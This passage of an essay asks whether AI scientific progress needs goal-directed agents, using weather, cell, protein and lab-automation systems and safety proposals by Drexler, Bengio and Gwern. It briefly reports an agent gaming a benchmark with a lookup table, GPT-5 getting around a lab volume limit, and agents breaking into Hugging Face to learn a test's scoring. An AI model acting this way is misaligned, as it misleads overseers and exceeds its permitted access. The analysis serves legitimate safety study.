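People had prepared the ground even better for weather forecasting than for protein structure prediction. National weather services have measured the atmosphere every day for generations, and anyone can check a forecast within days. But raw measurements are hard to learn from, because instruments change over time and are sparse across large areas such as the oceans.

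The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts solved this problem with a record called ERA5. It ran a single modern physics model over decades of old observations to fill the gaps consistently. ERA5 estimates the state of the whole atmosphere for every hour since 1940, on a grid with points about 31 kilometres apart. The centre built it mainly for studying the climate, much as crystallographers filled the Protein Data Bank for their own reasons.

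In 2023 DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network that learned from ERA5's records for 1979 to 2017. Let X<sub>t</sub> be the state of the atmosphere at hour t. The network learns a function F that gives the state six hours later from the two most recent states:

X<sub>t+6</sub> = F(X<sub>t</sub>, X<sub>t−6</sub>)

GraphCast then feeds its output back into F as the latest state. Forty steps give a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. It was more accurate than the European Centre's main physics-based forecast on about 90 per cent of 1,380 test measures, covering different quantities, heights and lead times.

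People contributed more to GraphCast than to AlphaFold. A physics model filled the gaps in ERA5, its training data, so GraphCast learned partly from equations that scientists had written down. Nobody had comparable working equations for how proteins fold.

GraphCast forecasts the weather extremely well but has no options to choose between and no preferences among outcomes. Yudkowsky put the ability to predict a complicated world at the centre of hard problems. GraphCast shows that this ability can exist without the rest of consequentialist cognition, at least when people have prepared the data.

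### Virtual cells and the trouble with scores

A virtual cell is a program that predicts how a living cell will respond to a change, such as a drug or a gene being turned down. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, set up the Virtual Cell Challenge to help prepare the field for machine learning. It openly modelled the annual contest on CASP.

Arc's researchers reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in human stem cells and measured the activity of about 18,000 genes in roughly 300,000 cells. Entrants could train on the results for 150 of the 300 genes and had to predict the results for others that Arc kept secret. The contest therefore had a definite question and a respectable set of data, though only for one type of cell.

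The weak point was the score, which combined three measures: whether a prediction identified the genes whose activity changed, whether it resembled the true effect more than it resembled the effects of other changes, and how large its average error was. On each measure, 0 meant the prediction was no better than a simple baseline that always predicts the average response, and 1 meant it was perfect. Any result below 0 counted as 0.

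Suppose one entrant scores 0.2 on all three measures, for an average of 0.2. Another scores 0.35 on the first two but makes enormous errors, so its third score is −3. Its average would be −0.77, but the −3 counts as 0, so its official average is 0.23 and it wins. Entrants soon noticed that they could give up on the third measure and raise the other two by transforming their predictions in ways that didn't make the predictions more biologically realistic. Arc responded by adding a prize that it judged on a wider range of measures.

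It was also unclear whether the field's large neural networks had learned much. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep-learning models on similar tasks and found that none beat deliberately simple baselines. One baseline, for example, predicted the effect of changing two genes at once by adding the effects of changing each gene alone.

Predictions of protein structure are much easier to score than predictions of a cell's response, because a protein usually has one main shape to compare them with. A cell's response is a noisy shift in thousands of quantities, and biologists don't agree on which of them matter. CASP's organisers also had a quarter of a century to refine their test before AlphaFold 2 entered it. Arc's experience suggests that choosing a good score is a substantial part of the human work, which is easy to overlook in a field where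 somebody did it long ago.

### Cancer

The AI news site Transformer argues that AlphaFold succeeded on one of biology's most tractable problems, and that "There is no Cancer Data Bank." It was responding to AI companies, which often say their systems will help cure cancer.

The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public project that began in 2006, holds detailed molecular data on tumours from more than 11,000 patients, but it mostly describes the tumours. To learn from examples how to cure them, a network would need data on what happened to similar patients under many different treatments, including treatments nobody has invented yet. The Protein Data Bank, by contrast, pairs each protein's sequence with the structure that AlphaFold has to predict.

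Transformer explains why such data are hard to get. Reading the contents of a cell kills it, so nobody can follow the same tumour cell as it changes. Cells grown in a dish lack the immune system, the blood supply and the other organs that a tumour affects. A lot of older data is in paper notebooks or on obsolete disks, often without details that would now matter.

The question is also vague, because "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases and a cure could be anything from a small molecule to a treatment made of living cells. Even a clear question, such as whether a drug keeps patients free of cancer for five years, takes at least five years to answer.

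The physician Emilia Javorsky makes a similar case on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, pointing out that AI already does well in parts of cancer medicine where people have prepared good data. Radiologists have labelled large numbers of mammograms, so a network can learn to spot breast cancer. Chemists have long lists of compounds that did or did not harm patients, so a network can estimate whether a new one will be toxic. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, so she has a reason to doubt the benefits promised from it. Her examples still fit the pattern in the other fields.

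Her argument is a problem for defenders of the consequentialism thesis, because she and Transformer both apply it to superintelligence, including the kind that plans. If they are right that the missing ingredient is slow observation of living bodies, an AI with goals would also have to wait for those observations.

### Would goals have helped?

| Field | Sharp question | Data | Trustworthy score | Results so far |
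|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Yes | Plentiful | Yes | Close to experiments for most single proteins |
| Weather | Yes | Plentiful | Yes | Better than physics-based forecasts on most measures |
| RNA structure | Yes | Scarce | Yes | Usually poor without a similar known structure |
| Virtual cells | Partly | Growing, but narrow | No | Often no better than simple baselines |
| Curing cancer | No | Large, but mostly without the answers | Slow | Progress on prepared parts only |

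We would expect this pattern if the reply were right, but also if goals had nothing to do with capability. A network learns by reducing its errors on examples, so it does badly when it has few examples or a misleading measure of error. The table is therefore good evidence that preparation matters, but very weak evidence that consequentialist cognition is what's missing. The sample is also small, and the fields differ in many other ways.

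To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to compare a solver that has goals with one that doesn't, using the same data. The RNA contests come fairly close to this, because the human experts had goals and could use the same archive as the automatic programs. Nearly everyone failed on the targets without a template, but the experts should have done well on them if goals were what the programs lacked. The shortage of known structures held back both the experts and the programs.

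The experts did have some advantages, two of which look like ones the thesis would predict. Four of the 2022 targets were artificial shapes designed by engineers, with no natural relatives to compare. According to Kretsch and colleagues, some experts worked out from the sequence what the engineers had been trying to build. In 2024 the leading group, Vfold, was unusually good at targets for which the standard search found few related sequences. For some of these, published papers contained useful evidence that the automatic search had missed. A person who wants the answer can look elsewhere when the usual search finds too little, whereas a fixed network can only use the input it receives.

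This supports the thesis only modestly. Programmers could automate a wider literature search without giving the program any goals of its own, just as Zytkow turned the search for a law's limits into a fixed routine. The experts' advantage was also small compared with the effect of having a template.

Defenders of the replacement claim can also say that the table leaves out their main point, which is that goals are needed to prepare a field, for instance to decide which RNA structures to measure next. That may well be true, but none of these contests tested it, because every entrant had to answer the same ready-made question.

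### Looking for a counterexample

The most promising candidates for a counterexample are general models, which their makers did not design for any one scientific field.

Several results on proteins appeared in late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes language models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. For five different targets, laboratory tests found evidence that some of the designs attached as intended. Губайловский reports in *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками и уже бросили вызов* that new versions of Anthropic's model Claude predicted the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins better than specialised networks did.

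These results weaken the case that one part of the human contribution was necessary. AlphaFold's engineers thought hard about triangles, frames and alignments, and a general model can apparently do useful work on proteins without them. But people have prepared the ground more thoroughly for proteins than for any other subject in biology. Even a protein that nobody has studied closely has the same chemistry as thousands that people have studied, and it often has relatives in the public databases.

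In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang notes that recent general models have trained on large amounts of biological data. He asked one of Anthropic's models to fold proteins as a human expert might, looked for signs of memorised answers in its reasoning, and concluded that such models rely on recall. Recall of whole proteins can't fully explain OpenAI's results because the designs were new, but a model could still have built those designs from familiar pieces.

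The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues at Google shows how much AI still depends on groundwork done by people. They gave twelve coding agents proteins from CASP's 2024 round and did not let them use other neural networks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 on the 100-point GDT scale when it could search the sequence and structure databases. Without the databases it averaged 24.1, a score that usually means the overall shape is wrong. When the databases contained no similar structure, the agents scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3. The agents also lacked a good way to judge their own work. Given two attempts by the same agent, standard formulas for the physical forces in a protein were barely better than a coin toss at picking the more accurate one.

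Earlier work with Claude depended more directly on preparation. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude had designed proteins, at a cost of up to $10,000 per target, by running open-source programs that specialists had already built.

Language may be a better example of a subject where people had not prepared the ground. GPT-3 learned to translate and do simple sums although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, without a set of translation problems or a score for translation. The internet already contained a huge number of translated passages and worked sums that people had written for each other, and a defender can count these as preparation. But under a definition that broad, hardly any subject would count as unprepared.

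The recent general models are also hard to use as evidence against the thesis, because a model that reasons through a design, writes code, runs it and tries again is not clearly an AI without goals. If one of them solved a hard problem in a field that nobody had prepared, defenders of the thesis could reasonably say that it succeeded by planning. A critic's best evidence would have to come from a system much more like AlphaFold, and such networks have so far needed people to supply the training examples.

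## Which of the human steps has AI taken over, and with what kind of system?

The human-pipeline reply also implies that an AI doing the work people did for AlphaFold will be goal-directed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built many systems that do parts of this work, mostly by running language models as agents. Some choose experiments or train new networks, and others use AlphaFold's predictions to design molecules. People still decide what these systems should achieve and usually how to measure it.

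### Choosing the problem

Ross King, who stressed that people define the problem for systems like AlphaFold, also builds machines meant to find problems themselves. His group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has added language models and automated reasoning to its robot scientist, Eve, to study brewer's yeast. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the researchers gave Eve data on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. The system then picked promising questions, recommended experiments, and used the results to revise its account of how yeast works.

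Eve is the strongest case of an AI choosing a problem, because nobody gave it a particular question. But people had already chosen the organism, so Eve chooses among questions about yeast, much as a chess program chooses among moves. King says that human scientists are still essential for setting research priorities.

Most other systems start with a question from a scientist. Google's Co-Scientist takes a research objective, and its agents write, criticise and revise hypotheses. It then ranks them in a tournament, as *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) explains.

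Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives two examples. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, but had not published the answer. When Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, it returned five possible explanations within two days, with his team's own at the top. In the second, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He picked two and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring.

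Five drugs are far too few to show that Co-Scientist is better than Peltz at this, and Google had an interest in telling success stories. Still, coming up with a good hypothesis is a step people used to do. In both examples, a scientist chose the problem, and people did the laboratory work that showed which ideas were right.

Robin, another system from 2025, had a similar division of labour. People asked it to find a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. According to *Robin* (2025), the system proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. After repeated rounds of laboratory tests, it identified the drug ripasudil as the most effective compound tested. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) explains that two of Robin's agents search the literature and a third, Finch, analyses data. Finch could handle only two types of data, and *General-Purpose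 Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) adds that it needed expert-written prompts to give reliable results.

Some of the same researchers then built Kosmos, which works on existing data. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). Kosmos then alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours, keeping a shared record of its findings to help it decide what to do next. Independent scientists judged 79.4 per cent of the statements in its reports to be accurate.

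In mathematics, AI has done much larger jobs, but people chose those too. Axiom Math (2026) announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's staff directed the agents, which finished in 24 days. Anthropic had already done the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using dozens of agents directed by one researcher. Mathematicians had proved both theorems long before.

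AI companies also chose which famous open problems their models should try to solve. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that using such problems as a benchmark harms the subject. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solutions are only a proxy for the real aim of mathematics, which is understanding. Alex Davies, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine a future in which machines make the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

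### Gathering the data

Crystallographers took half a century to fill the Protein Data Bank. In fields where experiments are quick and cheap, an AI can now choose a batch of experiments and use the results to choose the next.

Smith, Wong and colleagues report one such project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper way of making proteins without living cells. The proteins are made by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and other chemicals. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and software sent the results back to GPT-5. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures. The best one made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698.

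People did much of the work described in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). They chose the problem and decided to minimise the cost per gram. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots, and a checking program rejected any design the laboratory could not carry out. When GPT-5's notes showed that repeats of the same mixture gave very different results, the staff changed the chemical stocks to make the measurements more consistent.

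The largest improvement came in the fourth round. The team had just given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the existing record. They had also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Michael Jewett, whose group held the record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own, but GPT-5 had suggested one of his most important substitutions, a cheaper form of the building blocks of RNA, before the team gave it his paper.

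GPT-5 also tested about 24 times as many mixtures as Jewett's group had, so some of the gain may have come from the amount of testing rather than GPT-5's choices. Smith and colleagues did not give an ordinary optimisation program the same robots and number of attempts for comparison.

A project at Google gives better evidence of an AI changing its strategy after a failure. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) asked agents to design aptamers, short strands of DNA that attach to a chosen protein. Each round tested about 1,000 designs, took around ten days and cost at most about $3 per design.

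For one of the targets, the muscle protein myoglobin, 10.2 per cent of the new designs worked in the first round. In the second round the agents relied heavily on a compact folded shape called a G-quadruplex, and the success rate fell to 3.7 per cent. When the researchers tested the designs against other proteins, 81 per cent of the designs that attached to anything attached to the wrong proteins. The agent that analysed the data worked out, without human help, that G-quadruplexes were sticking to almost everything. In the third round the agents mostly switched to other shapes, and 33.5 per cent of the new designs worked.

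A predictor could not have replaced these experiments. Cutts and colleagues tried Boltz-2, a program that, like AlphaFold 3, predicts how molecules fit together. Given one design that worked and one that didn't, it would have picked the working one 49.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

Both projects depended on quick tests that gave a clear number for each design. Protein structures are much slower and more expensive to measure, and none of these agents has built anything like the Protein Data Bank. Robots also need people to maintain them, as the title of Sisson's (2026) article, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that automated laboratories existed before language-model agents, and that the agents still depend on the engineering behind them.

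### Setting the score

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs. The user describes a problem and supplies a simple program that solves it, usually badly, and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve also keeps a variety of programs, so that it doesn't only make small changes to the current best one.

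*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the task as

p* = argmax V(p)

where p is a program, V(p) is its score and p* is the program with the highest score. The system searches for p*, but *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides V.

Writing V can be difficult. Suppose a mathematician wants to place 20 points in a square so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. Her evaluator could run each program and measure the smallest distance between any two of its points. But if she forgot to check that the points were inside the square, a program could win by spreading them far beyond it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden requirements like this and working out what to reward.

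AlphaEvolve has helped design Google's next generation of AI chips and helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system, in which a language model writes versions of a scientific program and a search procedure decides which version to develop further. It has written software for tasks such as predicting the activity of nerve cells in zebrafish. Like AlphaEvolve, it needs a measure of quality to improve its programs.

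Some systems use an AI as the judge. Robin has a language model compare possible treatments, though its makers wrote that the model's judgements may need to match those of human scientists better. In the first three rounds of the Ginkgo project, a second language model acted as a senior scientist and graded GPT-5's designs. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low grades, and costs kept falling in the next two rounds, when the team picked designs at random. In the final round, the team used a marking scheme written by human experts. The second model's grades therefore had no clear value, and people set the measure that mattered throughout, cost per gram.

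### Designing the model

AlphaFold's engineers had to invent a network, write its code and train it. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how much of this AI can do by asking coding agents to rebuild existing biology tools. Each agent received training data and either the summary or the full text of the paper about a tool. It then had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access, to design and train its own version.

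One of the tools was ProteinMPNN, which does roughly the reverse of AlphaFold's job by finding a sequence that should fold into a given shape. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 trained versions that averaged 109.5 per cent of the original's score when it had the full paper, and 101 per cent when it had only the summary. The researchers don't think these versions were better tools overall, because the agent had concentrated on a single measure. An attempt at ProteinMPNN cost about $19 on average across all the agents. The researchers contrast this with OpenFold, the rebuilt AlphaFold 2, which took dozens of academics to build.

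The agents did much worse on RFdiffusion3, a more complex program that generates new protein shapes. Claude Opus 5's best attempt reached 60 per cent of the original's score, but none of the roughly 100 shapes it produced had more than a trace of the flat sheets that are common in natural proteins. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match the original because it had submitted a lookup table of known structures. Between 86 and 98 per cent of its designs were nearly identical to entries in the Protein Data Bank. Like Lenat's program Eurisko with its crews of 101, it had found an unintended way to do well under the rules.

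The agents may also have remembered some of the answers. The code for ProteinMPNN has been public for years, and an AI judge found signs in 17 of 24 attempts that an agent was recalling details it had not been given. People had supplied the data and the measure, and had already published the main idea. AlphaFold's designers had no such description to follow, so the test mainly shows that AI can now do the engineering.

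In another project, AI did more of the preparation. *Agentic AI platforms for autonomous training and rule induction* (2026) describes how researchers told a coding agent to build five other agents to predict which proteins attach to each other, including human and viral proteins. One agent collected data, another verified it, and the others turned the proteins into numbers, designed a network and ran the training. The researchers chose the question and checked whether the networks had learned real biological rules or relied on accidental features of the data.

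### Using the predictions

In the Virtual Lab, from James Zou's group at Stanford University, AI agents take the place of the biologists who use AlphaFold. A person gives a scientific problem to an agent that acts as the head of the laboratory, and this agent creates others with the expertise it selects for the project. Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) describes a project to find a better basis for a vaccine against recent variants of the Covid-19 virus. The lead agent created agents to act as an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist, and another agent criticised their ideas.

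The agents chose to work with nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies, partly because their size makes them easier to model. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*. The agents started from four known nanobodies and used ESM, a protein language model, to find promising mutations. A version of AlphaFold then predicted how each mutated nanobody would fit against the virus, and the program Rosetta estimated how strongly it would attach. The agents combined the three programs' results into a weighted score, so in this case AI also set a score. However, a reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, noted that nobody had validated the weights.

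The agents produced 92 designs in a few days. People then made the nanobodies in a laboratory, more than 90 per cent of them in soluble form. Two had gained the ability to attach to a new variant of the virus, and one of these attached to two new variants. Researchers would still have to show that they stop infection and are safe.

Zou estimates that people intervened about 1 per cent of the time, and they wrote a similar share of the words in the project. These figures probably understate the human contribution. The PREreview reviewer pointed out that many of the agents' words may not have been useful, and that a person had to correct basic errors in handling files and running tools. Zou's team also added software when the agents asked for it.

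In this project, AlphaFold described how molecules fit together, as it does in a human laboratory. Language-model agents decided which molecules to describe and how to use the descriptions. They still needed AlphaFold, and *AI for Biologists* (2026) makes the general point that an agent that only combines existing software can't accurately predict the structure of an unfamiliar protein without AlphaFold or a similar model.

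Later agents have done more with such tools. Adaptyv Bio, which sells protein testing, made and measured molecules designed by two of Anthropic's Claude models. It concluded that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks, though the company benefits if AI-designed proteins become popular. In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reported that agents working with laboratory robots had found proteins that attach very tightly to cancer targets.

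The strongest cases for each step are:

| Step | Case | What AI did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Yeast laboratory at Chalmers | Picked questions about yeast | Chose the organism and the research priorities |
| Gathering data | Google's aptamer agents | Chose what to test and changed strategy after a failure | Chose the target proteins, the test and the budget |
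| Setting the score | Virtual Lab | Combined three programs' results into one score | Tested the designs in the laboratory |
| Designing the model | Coding agents in ReproBAIT | Built and trained versions of existing tools | Supplied the idea, the data and the measure of success |
| Using the output | Virtual Lab | Used AlphaFold and other programs to design nanobodies | Chose the virus, fixed errors and made the nanobodies |

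### Which of these systems plan?

All of these systems select by results in some way, and none is a plain predictor like AlphaFold. We would expect this if the replacement claim were true. But some are fixed loops that people wrote around a model, while others choose their own next step and work around obstacles.

AlphaEvolve and Google's system for scientific software are fixed loops. They fit Yudkowsky's description of a search, where *x* is a program, *f* is what happens when the program runs and *S* is the evaluator, so they do consequentialist cognition about one narrow problem. But AlphaEvolve always repeats the same cycle of changing and scoring programs, so if its evaluator is faulty, it keeps searching for programs that the faulty evaluator scores highly.

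Co-Scientist is also mainly a loop, because its designers set up the cycle of writing, criticising and ranking hypotheses. Robin adds laboratory tests to a similar cycle. The language models in these systems can reason about what an experiment or drug would do, so they forecast more than AlphaFold does, but most of the persistence comes from the surrounding software.

The clearest planners are the coding agents in ReproBAIT, which had to turn a description into a working network and deal with problems along the way. Kosmos also decides what to investigate next based on what it has found. Google's aptamer agents planned within each round and changed their approach between rounds, although people fixed the number of rounds. The Virtual Lab is an intermediate case because its lead agent chose the team and the agents chose the method, but people designed the structure of their meetings.

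GPT-5 also worked with Ginkgo in a fixed series of rounds, but it sometimes looked for ways around a limit. In one design, it tried to change the required volume of a basic ingredient to make room for others. The checking program missed this, so the mixtures exceeded the allowed volume, and the staff then tightened the check.

### Was planning necessary or only convenient?

An agent's success doesn't show that the task needed an agent, because a fixed procedure might have done as well. The PREreview reviewer complained that the Virtual Lab's makers had not even compared it with asking ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues report that teams of specialised agents did better than teams of identical ones, but that comparison is between agents, not between agents and a fixed procedure.

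ReproBAIT comes closest to the right comparison. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also ran the original training code for two of the tools, unchanged, on the same processor and for the same 12 hours as the agents. For ProteinMPNN, the code reached 89 per cent of the published performance, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5 per cent when given the full paper. For RFdiffusion3, the code scored zero, while the best genuine attempt by an agent reached 60 per cent. The original code followed a fixed procedure, and RFdiffusion3's needed much more training time than it got. The agents could adapt their method to their results and the time they had.

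The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody had adjusted the original code to the time limit. A human engineer could have done so in advance and then left the code to run. So the experiment suggests that somebody or something had to adapt the method to new conditions, which people used to do and an agent did here. This is modest support for the replacement claim, but stronger than anything in the other cases.

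Planning seems more like a convenience when the task is to search a known range of candidates. Cutts and colleagues mention that earlier researchers had improved aptamers with genetic algorithms, which vary the best designs and keep the highest scorers without analysing why they score well. If people had given such an algorithm a score that penalised attaching to the wrong proteins, it would probably have eliminated most G-quadruplexes too. With the agents, people did not have to foresee that failure.

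Turning a model into a planner also takes very little code. The agents in the main ReproBAIT experiment ran in a simple loop: the model reasons, takes an action, reads the result and continues. When the researchers replaced this loop with Anthropic's and OpenAI's more elaborate coding software, the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ProteinMPNN changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. This fits Soares's remark that an agent is roughly an ordinary model plus a few lines of code. Researchers may therefore use agents because they are easy to set up, even for jobs that a fixed loop could do.

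People may still be able to choose the goal an agent pursues. Google's aptamer agents worked on myoglobin and on thrombin, a protein involved in blood clotting, because the researchers had assigned those targets. This resembles the situation Christiano described, but the researchers would have to change the target partway through a project to see whether the agents stopped pursuing the old one. People who can set an agent's task do not necessarily control how it pursues that task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

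## Are tools directed by people powerful enough?

Suppose defenders of the consequentialism thesis concede that people can direct very capable components that have no goals. Whether such components are enough depends on what people want from them, which might be scientific results, most of the wealth that AI could create, or protection from dangerous AI that somebody else builds. AlphaFold is good evidence that tools can deliver scientific results, at least in prepared fields. It is much weaker evidence about the economy, where tools have to compete with agents, and it has almost no bearing on protection.

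### Agents as one product among many

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "Comprehensive AI Services". A service is a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Developers would build systems for one task after another until the services covered nearly everything people want done, and agents would be one class of product among many.

Drexler's main example is translation, a task that ends once the system has turned one text into another. A superhuman translator might need extensive knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. But if its developers trained it for both quality and efficiency, it would use that knowledge only to translate the text it was given. He concludes that broad knowledge doesn't by itself lead to strategic behaviour.

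AI services would have to include developing new services. Drexler argues that AI will let people automate all human tasks bit by bit, including the parts of AI research that people still do. The systems that do this research would build other systems rather than rewrite themselves. A translation program, for example, would not need to be able to develop AI, and its developers could test each version before releasing it. People would supply the goals, and in 2019 Drexler also expected them to keep making the fundamental inventions for some time, though coding agents can now do much of the engineering.

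In a later essay, Drexler considers larger jobs, such as developing a drug or building a factory. These need planning, so he divides the work among several systems, an arrangement he calls an open agency. Suppose a company wants a malaria drug. Some models propose twenty research programmes, and others estimate the costs and look for flaws. The directors choose one programme. Separate agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while other systems monitor the results and help the directors revise the plan.

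An open agency contains plenty of consequentialist cognition, since its models search for plans that would work. But Drexler stresses that no single system sets the goal, makes the plan and carries it out. The arrangement's safety therefore depends on how well the critics and directors can recognise a bad plan. He adds that one large model could in principle fill all of these roles. In that case, the planner and the critic could share the same blind spot.

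Ngo has objected that AI systems will be very uncompetitive if people have to understand what each part does and how the parts fit together. AlphaFold partly supports him, because its second version did far better after engineers replaced separate prediction and search stages with a more unified network. Drexler thinks large projects are different. He thinks a company that merged planning, decisions and auditing into one opaque process would be much worse off and would only seem simpler, though he gives no figures.

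### An AI that explains and predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to build a single component with very general knowledge and no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to act in the world, and argue that people risk losing control of a system only if it has all three. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and would only estimate probabilities. They cite AlphaFold as an example of scientific progress that didn't require an agent.

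One part of Scientist AI, the world model, would propose theories to explain the data. It would give each theory a weight:

weight = P(data | theory) × 2<sup>−L</sup>

The first term is the probability of the data if the theory is true, and L is the theory's length in bits. Ten extra bits divide a theory's weight by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system is therefore unlikely to adopt theories with hidden agendas, because describing an agenda takes extra bits.

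The other part would answer questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one implies a 40 per cent chance that a drug will damage the liver while the other implies no chance. Scientist AI would answer 20 per cent. A network trained in the usual way might rely on one theory and answer 40 per cent or zero.

People would still run the experiments, but the system would suggest them. It would prefer experiments with a high information gain:

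gain = H(result) − H(result | theory)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and the second term is the average uncertainty that would remain if one knew which theory was right. If both theories predict the same result, the gain is zero. If one theory gives a positive result a 90 per cent chance and the other gives it 10 per cent, both results are equally likely before the experiment, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the right theory would reduce this to 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

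This part of Scientist AI does consequentialist cognition, because it chooses experiments by what they would reveal. The proposal confines the search to one narrow question with a fixed score, but it doesn't show that discovery can happen without such cognition. Bengio and colleagues still see a danger that the system would favour experiments that tamper with its sources of information. They suggest having it reason about an imaginary world that its own computations cannot affect.

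*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the question-answering part in more detail. Software would relabel the training text so that the predictor doesn't learn to copy the people who wrote it. If a company stated that its drug was safe, the software would record only that the company said so, and the predictor would estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Training would use a fixed set of data and would never reward a predictor for what happened after somebody used its answers. AlphaFold's training already met that condition. If a user needed the system to act, separate code that people can inspect would choose the actions, and the predictor would estimate the harm each could do. The system would withhold its answer if the risk exceeded a set level.

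They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do about equally well in training, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented. The researchers give reasons to think both quantities are small, but they don't measure them.

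The proof covers only danger from hidden goals inside the predictor, not ordinary errors, misuse or the safety of any agent someone builds around it. The 2025 paper describes how a user could build such an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal and then taking that action. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system that also needs independent checks and operational controls.

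### Why tools might lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools and will outcompete them in the market.

The economic argument is that people want results, and waiting for a human to approve each action delays them. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/h times as fast. In a trading system where a human overseer causes half the delay, even infinitely fast software would only double the speed. So the faster the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing the overseer. People can also make the results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the humans' mistakes.

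Gwern's argument about intelligence has four steps:

1. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to answer questions and take no other action.
2. Where acting helps, an agent can do better than a tool.
3. With enough data to learn when acting helps, an agent will therefore do at least as well as a tool everywhere.
4. Acting helps almost everywhere, because learning itself involves choices: which part of the input to study, how long to compute, which examples to learn from, how to design the network and which new data to collect.

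Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest whole-number temperature, from 1 to 1,024 degrees, at which a reaction works. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, she needs ten tests. If she tests temperatures at random, she needs about 1,500 on average, because she has to hit both the right temperature and the one just below it. Gwern cites a general result that, on some simple problems, letting the learner choose its examples cuts the number needed to bring the error down to ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

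His main example of a tool that became an agent is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it as good as a professional. Then it played against itself, explored positions that weren't in its data from human games, and became superhuman.

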